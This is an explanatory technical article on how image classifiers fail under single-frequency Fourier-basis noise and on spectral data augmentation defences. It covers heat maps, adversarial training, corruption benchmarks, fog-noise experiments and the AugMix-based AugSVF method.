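# Fourier-basis and spectral data augmentation as defenses against frequency-specific fragility in image classifiers

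## Frequency-specific fragility and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Good classifiers rarely err on test pictures that resemble their training data, but many fail when a faint, regular pattern of stripes is added, even though a person can still easily recognise the object. The damage depends on the spacing and direction of the stripes. Among patterns of equal strength, some barely affect accuracy and others can reduce it to the level of guessing. This dependence is called frequency-specific fragility. The defences discussed below are forms of spectral augmentation, which covers any training-time change to images that is defined by its effect on their frequency content.

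Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-100 is a related dataset with a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and its images are usually fed to networks at 224×224 pixels. Most of the classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image.

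### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of sine waves. For one colour channel of N×N pixels with brightness x(m,n), it yields a complex number for each pair of whole numbers (u,v):

S(u,v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m,n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

The pair (u,v) gives the number of cycles a wave completes down and across the image. Its distance from (0,0) gives the frequency, and its direction gives the orientation. A wave at (0,3) makes three vertical light-and-dark bands, and one at (3,3) makes diagonal bands. The finest wave along either axis has N/2 cycles and alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The magnitude of S(u,v) is the wave's amplitude, which measures how much contrast it contributes, and the angle of S(u,v) is its phase, which determines where the crests fall. Shifting the image sideways, with wrap-around at the border,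 changes the phases but not the amplitudes. Because pixel values are real numbers, S(u,v) and S(−u,−v) have equal magnitude and opposite phase, so a real wave normally occupies two cells of the spectrum.

Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface. Surfaces such as sky, walls and fur change slowly over many pixels, and sharp boundaries take up little of the image. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) found this concentration by averaging the spectra of all CIFAR-10 validation images. According to *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), low frequencies hold coarse shape and layout, while high frequencies hold edges, repeated textures and pixel-level variation.

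A classifier has reason to use both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like simple blobs of colour, yet accuracy exceeded 30%. With only high frequencies left, the images looked almost empty to a human, yet accuracy reached 50%. Faint fine detail therefore carries information about the label, and a network that relies on it will lose accuracy when something disturbs that detail.

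### Fourier-basis noise and its strength

Fourier-basis noise is a sine-wave pattern of one frequency and one orientation, added to an image at a set strength. Yin and colleagues define it through a matrix U of the same size as the image channel. U has ℓ2 norm 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at one cell and that cell's mirror image. The perturbed image is

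X̃ = X + r · v · U

where v sets the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random, with a separate draw for each colour channel. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write U as an explicit cosine, A·cos(2πf·d − φ), with d the distance along the wave's direction and φ the phase, and point out that the two definitions coincide. They also clip the result to the permitted range of pixel values, which shaves a little off the wave wherever the picture is already near black or white.

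The norm is easier to interpret when converted to pixel values. A squared cosine averages one half, so the squared entries of U add up to A²·N²/2. Setting this sum to 1 gives a peak amplitude of A = √2/N, which is 0.044 for a 32×32 image and 0.0063 for a 224×224 image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). These values are usually compared with the limit in adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradients to find a harmful change to the pixels and commonly allow each pixel to change by at most 8/255, or 0.031.

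| Image size | Norm of the wave, per channel | Peak change (0 to 1 scale) | Multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| 32×32 | 2 | 0.088 | 2.8 |
| 32×32 | 4 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 224×224 | 15.7 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 224×224 | 24 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| 224×224 | 40 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

Comparing peaks somewhat overstates the difference between the wave and an attack that changes every pixel equally, because the wave reaches its peak only along its crests. An attack that moves every pixel of a 32×32 channel by the full 8/255 has a norm of 32 × 0.031, or almost exactly 1, so it has the same energy as a unit-norm wave. At norm 4 the wave is clearly visible, and Soklaski and colleagues judge it about as visually disruptive as the most severe corruptions in the standard tests. Results at that strength are therefore much better evidence of robustness to visible interference than to hidden attacks.

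The outcome depends on the sign and range of r. The stripes are grey when all three channels receive the same sign and coloured when the signs differ. Soklaski and colleagues found that grey waves do more harm at high frequencies and coloured waves do more harm at middle and low frequencies; earlier work had tested only random signs. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, describe r as a random number anywhere between −1 and 1. Taken literally, this halves the average strength at a given v, so two maps with the same nominal norm may not be comparable.

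### Heat maps and the single worst wave

A Fourier heat map shows how a classifier's error rate varies with the frequency of the noise added to its images. For each cell (i,j), the experimenter adds the corresponding wave to every test image and colours the cell by the share of images misclassified. The lowest frequency is at the centre and the highest are towards the edges. The two halves of the map mirror each other, so a 32×32 map needs a little over 500 distinct waves. A full 224×224 map needs about 25,000, and testing them all on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes more than a billion classifications. Published maps therefore often use a sample of the images or show only the centre. For ImageNet, with waves of norm 15.7, Yin and colleagues show the central 63×63 cells.

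Two numbers summarize such a map. The mean error over all cells estimates the harm from an arbitrary wave. The maximum is the error under a single-frequency attack, in which an adversary finds the wave that causes the most errors and adds it to every test image. Soklaski and colleagues report both for a Wide ResNet, a common convolutional architecture, trained with only random flips and crops as augmentation. The network misclassifies 5.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

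| Norm of the wave | CIFAR-10: mean error | CIFAR-10: worst wave | CIFAR-100: mean error | CIFAR-100: worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 83% | 55% | 92% |
| 2 | 46% | 88% | 74% | 98% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| 4 | 68% | 90% | 88% | 99% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate. At norm 1, the error for the worst wave is already close to that level, while the mean error is still far below it. At low norms, the gap between the two columns shows how unevenly the weakness is spread across the spectrum. At norm 4, error is high over most of the map, so the gap is not very informative. The mean is also biased toward high frequencies, because it weights all cells equally and waves longer than four pixels occupy only about a fifth of a 32×32 map.

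*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) describes the attack as a search over two whole numbers that needs only the labels the target returns, not its weights, confidence scores or training data. Tsuzuku and Sato chose one wave for ImageNet and used it against four architectures. With a peak of 10/255, it changed the predicted label on 35% to 50% of the images, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise within the same limit. With a peak of 20/255, it changed 62% to 76%, compared with 15% to 20% for noise. A changed label is not always an error, since the first label may have been wrong already. The most harmful frequencies on ImageNet lay in the middle of the spectrum, which is evidence against the common belief that networks are weak only to fine detail.

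Stronger waves reduce accuracy more. Yin and colleagues found that some waves of norm 15.7 cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from about 76% on clean images to below 30%. Some waves of norm 24 cut it to below 10%, while the content of the picture stayed recognisable. At norm 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map.

Those measurements come from networks of 2018 and 2019, and there is less evidence from newer ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, drew heat maps for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, after training with variants of the label-free method DINOv2. Their modified training lowered the error over much of the map, most of all at low to middle frequencies, but raised it in part of the middle-to-high range. Other recent tests use noise that fills a band of neighbouring frequencies. *Contrast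 Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on two InternVL 3 models, which answer questions about images. Noise of equal energy reduced both models' accuracy far more at the frequencies where they detect faint patterns best. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), two ImageNet models differ mainly in their resistance to noise in high-frequency bands, and the gap narrows at low and middle frequencies. Sensitivity thus remains uneven in newer architectures. These results do not establish how far a single wave would lower accuracy in current models, because band noise spreads its energy over many waves and none of the results is directly comparable with the norm-24 figure.

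### Why single waves might do so much damage

Convolution partly explains this fragility. When a filter slides across a sine wave and wraps around at the border, the output is the same wave, made stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted. A filter thus has one gain for each frequency, and the gains multiply across a stack of layers. After ten layers, a wave with a gain of 1.2 at each layer is about six times stronger, while one with a gain of 0.8 shrinks to about a tenth. Tsuzuku and Sato prove a general version for layers with several channels. If there are no nonlinear steps and no layer reduces the resolution, some single wave, with some weighting of the colour channels, changes the output at least as much as any other input change of the same norm.

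For real networks, which have nonlinear steps, the support is experimental. Tsuzuku and Sato ran the same test on multi-layer perceptrons, which have no sliding filters, and in most cases found no comparable sensitive spots. The convolutional networks also differed from one another, and on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, three of the four architectures barely reacted to the attack.

Architecture explains the shape of the weak directions but not which frequencies a network comes to depend on, which another hypothesis attributes to training. Many settings of the weights fit the training images equally well, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the error, tends towards some of them over others. This tendency is called its implicit bias. According to the hypothesis, the solutions it tends towards in convolutional networks respond mainly to a few frequencies,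 meaning that they have a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm (the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients). A theorem gives this idea a precise form for linear convolutional networks. Noise at one of those few frequencies would then drown out much of the information the network uses to classify an image. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that vision models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which vary with the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This is consistent with training playing a role, but it doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause. The heat maps are also ambiguous. At norm 1 the damage is concentrated, as the hypothesis predicts, but on CIFAR-10 at norm 4 an ordinary network fails at nearly every frequency except the lowest.

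### Adversarial training

The standard defence against small hostile perturbations, and the rival against which spectral augmentation has to prove itself, is adversarial training. It replaces the ordinary goal of low loss on the training images with low loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of max { loss(X + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The loss grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ε is the limit on the perturbation δ. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit and repeats. It then updates the weights using the perturbed image. A typical version of the inner attack, which Vaish and colleagues use for a comparison, takes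 five steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation. It also often lowers accuracy on clean images.

An adversarial perturbation can combine any frequencies and differs from image to image, whereas Fourier-basis noise is a single wave. However, the waves in the usual heat maps are stronger than any that a network sees in adversarial training with an 8/255 limit, because on a 32×32 image a wave within that limit has a norm of at most 0.71. Any resistance the network shows to the stronger waves must therefore come from generalisation.

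### Corruption benchmarks and their scores

Common corruptions are non-adversarial forms of image damage, such as sensor noise, blur, fog and compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the standard collections, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. Each applies every type of corruption to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) reports 19 types for CIFAR-10-C and 15 for the ImageNet-C protocol. The types differ in frequency content, and Zhang and colleagues class brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency, the blurs and snow as middle-frequency, and the random noises as high-frequency. They put effects such as JPEG compression in a mixed group. A method can therefore do better on noise but worse on fog, a difference that an average over all types will hide.

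Corruption accuracy is a classifier's accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities. It is easy to interpret, but the set of corruptions is not the same in every paper. Yin and colleagues used 15 types on CIFAR-10-C, and for ImageNet-C they applied 12 types themselves instead of using the published files, which are compressed.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a model f with a baseline model f₀. With E(k,s) as the error on corruption type k at severity s, and K types in all,

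mCE = (1/K) · Σₖ [ Σₛ E(k,s) of f ÷ Σₛ E(k,s) of f₀ ]

usually multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and the baseline itself scores 100. Yin and colleagues take an ordinarily trained network as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C. Vaish and colleagues use AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, on ImageNet-C, and there an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 already scores 76.7 with no defence at all. On the smaller Tiny ImageNet they switch to a ResNet-18, and for CIFAR they give no mCE. Scores with different baselines are not comparable.

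A defence can also improve corruption accuracy while worsening mCE. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, adversarial training raises corruption accuracy from 77% to 81% but has an mCE of 108, which is worse than no defence. This happens because mCE divides the model's error on each corruption by the baseline's error. On brightness changes, the baseline's error is 5% and the adversarially trained network's is 13%, so a difference of eight points becomes a ratio of 2.6. Large improvements on noise, where the baseline does badly, do not make up for this because a ratio cannot fall below zero.

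Two later benchmarks test whether robustness gains carry over to other kinds of corruption. ImageNet-3DCC, from 2022, uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene, so its corruptions vary with distance from the camera. ImageNet-C-bar, which Mintun, Kirillov and Xie introduced in 2021, collects corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, including single-frequency grey noise and concentric sine waves. These two resemble the training data of a network augmented with sine waves, so for such a network a gain on ImageNet-C-bar is weaker evidence of general robustness than the same gain on ImageNet-3DCC.

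## Gaussian noise and fog noise: training on a single frequency profile

One of the simplest ways to make a classifier tolerate disturbed images is to train it on noisy ones. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution. It has the same average strength at every frequency, so training on it exposes a network to a small amount of every sine wave at once. A disturbance's frequency profile is its average strength at each frequency, so Gaussian noise has a flat profile.

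Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that training with Gaussian noise improves accuracy on many common corruptions but lowers it on fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on those two. Yin and colleagues then tested whether the frequency content of the corruptions explains this pattern.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

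The CIFAR-10 model is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels (Wide ResNet-28-10), and the ImageNet model is a ResNet-50. For each batch, the training program draws a noise level at random between zero and a maximum, adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation, and clips the pixels to the permitted range. The maximum is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At level 0.1, the noise in one 32×32 channel has a norm of about 3.2, not far below the norm of 4 used for the waves in the heat maps. But the noise spreads its energy over more than 500 waves, so each wave has a norm of only about 0.14.

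Yin and colleagues compared this network with three others. The first had ordinary ("natural") training with only flips and crops, the second had adversarial training, and the third used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. AutoAugment is not a spectral augmentation, because its transformations are not defined by frequency. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities, for a selection of the 15 corruptions.

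| | Natural | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
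| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both raise average accuracy on corrupted images, mostly through large gains on noise, glass blur and pixelation, but both lower accuracy on fog by about 17 points. AutoAugment does better than natural training on every corruption except pixelation, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

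Averages over severity understate the losses on the most severe corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' version of the experiment, the noise-trained network scored 92% on the mildest fog, only three points below the ordinary network, but 38% against 77% on the thickest. On the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network scored 86%, the adversarially trained one 55% and the noise-trained one 19%, where chance is 10%. Stronger training noise lowered corruption accuracy further. With a maximum level of 0.4 on CIFAR-10, it fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%.

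The size of the contrast loss is less certain than the size of the fog loss. Over all contrast severities, Ford and colleagues measured 92% accuracy for the ordinary network, while Yin and colleagues measured 82%. Both report 77% for adversarial training, which therefore lowers accuracy on contrast by either fifteen points or five. Training with Gaussian noise lowers it by a large amount against either baseline.

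The pattern is similar on ImageNet. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy over 12 corruptions from 51% to 57%, and accuracy on Gaussian noise itself from 45% to 70%. But accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. AutoAugment reached 59% on average, 65% on fog and 57% on contrast.

These ImageNet losses nearly disappear in the JPEG-compressed files published as ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3, another convolutional network, on the thickest fog. When they applied the fog themselves, noise training cut accuracy from 51% to 40%. On the compressed files, it cut accuracy only from 43% to 40%. Compression had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy but not the noise-trained network's, which hid most of the loss. Researchers who use only the published files can therefore miss a real loss on fog.

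### Why mCE barely improves

Training with Gaussian noise raises corruption accuracy by almost six points but improves mCE by only two points over natural training, because of fog and contrast. The naturally trained network misclassifies 10% of foggy images and the noise-trained network misclassifies 28%, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio for contrast is 2.4. The ratios for the other 13 corruptions average 0.73, so the mCE would be 73 instead of 98 without fog and contrast.

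Two networks with the same corruption accuracy can have clearly different mCE scores. Yin and colleagues also trained a network behind a low-pass filter. Its corruption accuracy is 83%, the same as the noise-trained network's, but it has a lower mCE of 89 because it gains less on noise and loses less on fog and contrast. mCE divides by the baseline's error, so it weighs those losses more heavily than accuracy does.

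### The case for a frequency trade-off

Yin and colleagues measured the frequency profile of a corruption by subtracting each clean image from its corrupted version, taking the Fourier transform of the difference and averaging the magnitudes over all CIFAR-10 validation images. Fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies. Blur counts as a high-frequency corruption because it removes fine detail. Gaussian noise has a flat profile, but it obscures high frequencies most easily because natural images have little energy there. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on such noise learns to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which makes it more resistant to corruptions of fine detail but more vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions.

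Several of their experiments support this. With waves of norm 4, both noise training and adversarial training greatly reduce the error at high frequencies and somewhat increase it at the very lowest. With random noise of norm 8 confined to the narrowest band around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network has less than half the error rate of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. In high-frequency bands, it has a higher error rate than both.

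The low-pass filter is a more direct test because it forces a network to use low frequencies. The filter raises accuracy on Gaussian blur from 73% to 89% and lowers it on fog from 90% to 82% and on contrast from 82% to 69%, as the hypothesis predicts. But it raises accuracy on shot noise only from 68% to 74%, while noise training reaches 92%. Reliance on low frequencies therefore explains only a small part of why noise training improves accuracy on noisy images. The network must also learn to recognise objects despite noise in the frequencies it still uses.

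A high-pass filter that removed only one row and one column of the spectrum, including the average brightness, gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on every corruption, much more on shot noise (68% to 54%) than on fog (90% to 88%). On ImageNet, the same kind of filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and accuracy on contrast from 44% to 49%.

Adversarial training never uses random noise, so its similar record needs an explanation. Ford and colleagues offer one from geometry. For a linear classifier, a flat plane separates the images it labels correctly from the errors. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance

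d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original. Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several real networks and found them close to this relation. Training that pushes back the nearest error should thus also reduce errors in random noise, and the reverse. Yin and colleagues add that the perturbations that fool an ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while those that fool an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency. This fits the weakness to fog.

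### The fog-noise experiment

If frequency content were all that mattered, training on noise with the profile of fog should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues built such noise from the same waves U(i,j) that they used for heat maps. For each wave they measured how strongly it typically appears in the difference between a foggy image and the original. They then gave each wave a random coefficient of matching size and added all the waves together:

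fog noise = Σ g(i,j) · U(i,j), with each g(i,j) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(i,j)

Averaged over many draws, fog noise is as strong as fog at every frequency. Training on it lowered the error at low frequencies in the heat map, but the trained network did worse on real fog than the ordinary network at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
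| Natural training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The loss grows from 5 points to 28. Averaged over the five severities, the fog-noise network scores 75%, compared with 72% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 90% for the ordinary network.

The trade-off hypothesis does not easily explain that near-tie. Fog noise is strongest at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise damages images most at high frequencies. If the loss on fog came only from a shift towards low frequencies, training on the two kinds of noise should have had opposite effects. Both do almost the same harm, so much of the loss probably has a different cause.

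### What a frequency profile leaves out

The difference between fog and fog noise becomes clear in a simple formula. Fog of strength t mixes an image X with a smooth, pale cloud pattern F, giving (1 − t)·X + t·F. The change to the image is

C(X) − X = t·F − t·X

The term −t·X is a faint negative of the image, and it weakens every wave in the image by the same factor. Lowering the contrast only pulls each pixel towards the mean brightness m, so the change is −t·(X − m). The frequency profile of this change is a scaled copy of the image's profile. Contrast loss shrinks high and low frequencies in equal proportion, but it counts as a low-frequency corruption because natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies.

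An average of magnitudes discards the phase, so it doesn't show that this negative always weakens the image's waves. Suppose a wave in the image has amplitude 10 and t is 0.4. The negative reduces the wave to 6 every time. A random wave of amplitude 4 whose crests line up with either the crests or the troughs of the image's wave is equally likely to raise it to 14 or reduce it to 6. In other positions, the random wave also moves the crests. A network that trains on fog noise therefore trains on images whose waves have shifted and, on average, grown stronger, but it doesn't systematically train on images whose contrast has faded.

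The profile also ignores how the disturbance depends on the image. Fog removes more contrast, in absolute terms, from a high-contrast image than from a low-contrast one, while fog noise has the same distribution for both. Real fog also lightens dark areas, whereas zero-mean noise darkens an image as often as it lightens it.

A low error near the centre of a heat map is also weak evidence of robustness to fog. The fog-noise network trained on added waves, the same kind of disturbance that heat maps test, and it improved at low frequencies. That improvement did not carry over to fog, which combines an added pattern with a loss of contrast.

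### Competing explanations

Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high-frequency information more easily than low-frequency information. In their filtering experiments, accuracy dropped far faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. This explains why training on fog noise hurts performance, but it does not by itself explain why the network became more robust to low-frequency waves while becoming less robust to fog.

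*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the training images, arguing that random changes to low frequencies destroy the statistics of natural images. This fits the formula above, since fog noise scrambles the relations between an image's waves, which fog preserves.

Another possibility is that training with any strong additive noise makes a network ignore faint variation. Fog and reduced contrast make the informative variation faint, so such a network would discard what it needs. This would explain why the losses are similar under Gaussian noise and fog noise, and why Ford and colleagues found that stronger training noise hurts more. Training on fog noise combined with random reductions in contrast would test this conjecture, which predicts that most of the loss would then disappear.

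Whether a network can do without low frequencies also depends on the dataset. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images whose class depends on fine texture, such as tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces. They removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images of a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on clean images and by up to 40% under mild fog. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.6%, and accuracy under fog followed nearly the same curve as clean accuracy. The asymmetry Yin and colleagues propose thus fits photographs of objects better than images of textures.

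Şirin and colleagues also filtered the foggy test images, which removed much of the fog before the images reached the network, so the gain under fog doesn't mean that the networks learned to ignore it. The high-pass filter on ImageNet probably helped for the same reason. Accuracy under fog still stayed well below clean accuracy, because fog also disturbs high frequencies and the filtered networks depended on those more.

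### A partial test on vision transformers

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating them on a newer architecture, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on 10,000 images corrupted with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur at one of three strengths. Despite the paper's title, they used these ordinary corruptions rather than gradient-based attacks.

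Each copy became more accurate on the corruption it had trained on. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 65% to between 73% and 75%, with the largest gain after training on the strongest blur. Accuracy on the other corruption and on clean images hardly changed. In Yin and colleagues' results, by contrast, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 73% to 79% and lowered accuracy on clean images by almost three points.

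The difference may come from the architecture or from the training. At most ten passes over 10,000 images change an already trained network much less than noise throughout training does. Gao and colleagues also call blur a low-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and colleagues group it with the high-frequency ones, so the missing transfer does not test the trade-off between low and high frequencies. Fog and contrast would test it, but Gao and colleagues did not include them. It is still unknown whether noise training reduces accuracy on fog as much for a vision transformer as for a convolutional network.

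### Choosing the frequencies, or mixing many

Noise can also be limited to selected frequencies. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, *Data Augmentation using Fourier-Basis Noise*, Fattahi Mehr (2022) defined fixed sets of frequencies and trained networks on images with waves added from one set. Training with high-frequency sets made networks significantly more robust to common corruptions than a baseline network. This agrees with the gains from Gaussian noise but does not show whether accuracy on fog fell. In a master's thesis at the same university, *Learning data augmentation policies for computer vision using additive Fourier-basis noise*, Zeng (2023) used reinforcement learning to select the waves. In this method, a program tries combinations of waves and favours those that score better. The combinations it found also beat the baseline, and adding other augmentation techniques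 improved the results further.

Yin and colleagues drew a similar lesson from AutoAugment, that a network needs varied training images to resist varied corruptions. To test this more directly, they trained networks on every available corruption except one, at a single severity, and tested each network on the one left out. For 12 of the 13 corruptions tested, the network was more accurate than a naturally trained one. Accuracy reached 94% on Gaussian blur and 90% on contrast. Some of these gains are unsurprising. The network tested on speckle noise, for example, had trained on shot noise, which is very similar. No other corruption in the set closely resembles fog, and accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

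Variety in training therefore prevented the harm that training on a single kind of noise does to performance on fog, but it added little protection. AutoAugment did better, at 95%, but its heat map shows that the network still errs more often than the ordinary network at some frequencies. Soklaski and colleagues want to close this gap with a network that resists waves of particular frequencies and keeps the broad robustness that mixed augmentations provide.

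## Sine waves added to AugMix

Soklaski and colleagues build on AugMix, a training method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019) to protect networks against corruptions absent from their training. AugMix distorts training images with simple operations such as rotation. Applying many operations in a row makes the images more varied, but they soon stop looking like photographs. AugMix avoids this by blending several lightly distorted copies with the original.

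### How AugMix works

For each training image x, the program does the following:

1. It makes three copies and puts each through a chain of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, giving c₁(x), c₂(x) and c₃(x).
2. It draws random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the copies.
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends that average with the original.

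x_aug = (1 − m)·x + m·[w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x)]

By default, every set of weights is equally likely, as is every value of m. Five of the nine operations are spatial: rotation, and shears and shifts along either axis. The other four alter tone by stretching the contrast automatically, equalising the histogram, reducing the number of brightness levels or inverting the bright pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and direct changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness because these overlap with the corruptions in the benchmarks.

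The program makes two augmented versions of each image in this way and feeds them to the network together with the original. If p, p₁ and p₂ are the three lists of class probabilities that the network returns, and y is the correct label, the training loss is

loss(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

where λ sets the weight of the second term, the consistency loss. This term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions lie from their average M:

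JS = ⅓ · [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], with M = (p + p₁ + p₂)/3

KL(p‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over classes of p·log(p/M). Suppose the network puts the probability of "cat" at 90% for the original and one augmented version but at 30% for the other, with "dog" taking the rest. The average prediction, M, is then 70% cat, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the three KL divergences from M, is 0.19. It is zero when the predictions are identical and cannot exceed log 3, about 1.1. Only the prediction for the original image is compared with the label, so the augmented versions affect training only through the consistency loss, which penalises disagreement.

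Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random operations without blending lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss to them lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the complete method gave 11.2%. The consistency loss requires the network to process three versions of every image, so training takes three times the computation of standard training, according to Vaish and colleagues.

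AugMix also reduces error under Fourier-basis noise at middle and high frequencies, but Hendrycks and colleagues tested mostly coloured stripes. When Soklaski and colleagues added grey stripes of norm 2, some high-frequency ones raised AugMix's error on CIFAR-10 to about 80%.

### A sine wave as a tenth operation

To remove this weakness, Soklaski and colleagues add a random sine wave to the list of operations. They call the result AugSVF, for its spatial, "vision" (tone-changing) and Fourier operations. Whenever AugSVF selects the sine wave, it draws a frequency, an orientation, a norm between 1 and 2, and a phase of 0, 120 or 240 degrees.

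The program draws each distinct frequency with equal probability. Drawing uniformly from all waves would favour fine stripes, which occupy most of the spectrum.

In an example from the paper, the program shears and then rotates the first copy of an image, equalises the histogram of the second, and rotates the third before adding a sine wave to it. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and m is 0.6. The finished image is then 40% original, 30% sheared and rotated copy, 12% equalised copy and 18% rotated copy with the sine wave. A wave added with a norm of 1.5 has a norm of only 0.27 in the finished image, and its crests change the brightness by about 3 levels out of 255.

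Such dilution is typical, because a chain's average weight is one third and the average of m is one half. A wave therefore keeps about a sixth of its strength unless a later operation in the chain changes it. Slightly fewer than half of the augmented images contain a wave, since an image goes through six operations on average and only one operation in ten is a sine wave. The stripes AugSVF trains on are thus mostly faint, despite their nominal norms of 1 to 2.

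### Effects on common corruptions

Soklaski and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with several sets of operations, using four random seeds for each. They report classification error and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images for which its confidence is 70%. All values in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

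| Operations | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | Calibration, CIFAR-10-C | Calibration, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 53.6 | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| Sine waves | 6.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 46.4 | 16.0 | 25.2 |
| Spatial | 5.6 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 | 12.2 | 21.3 |
| Spatial and sine waves | 5.9 | 11.6 | 27.5 | 38.6 | 9.8 | 18.0 |
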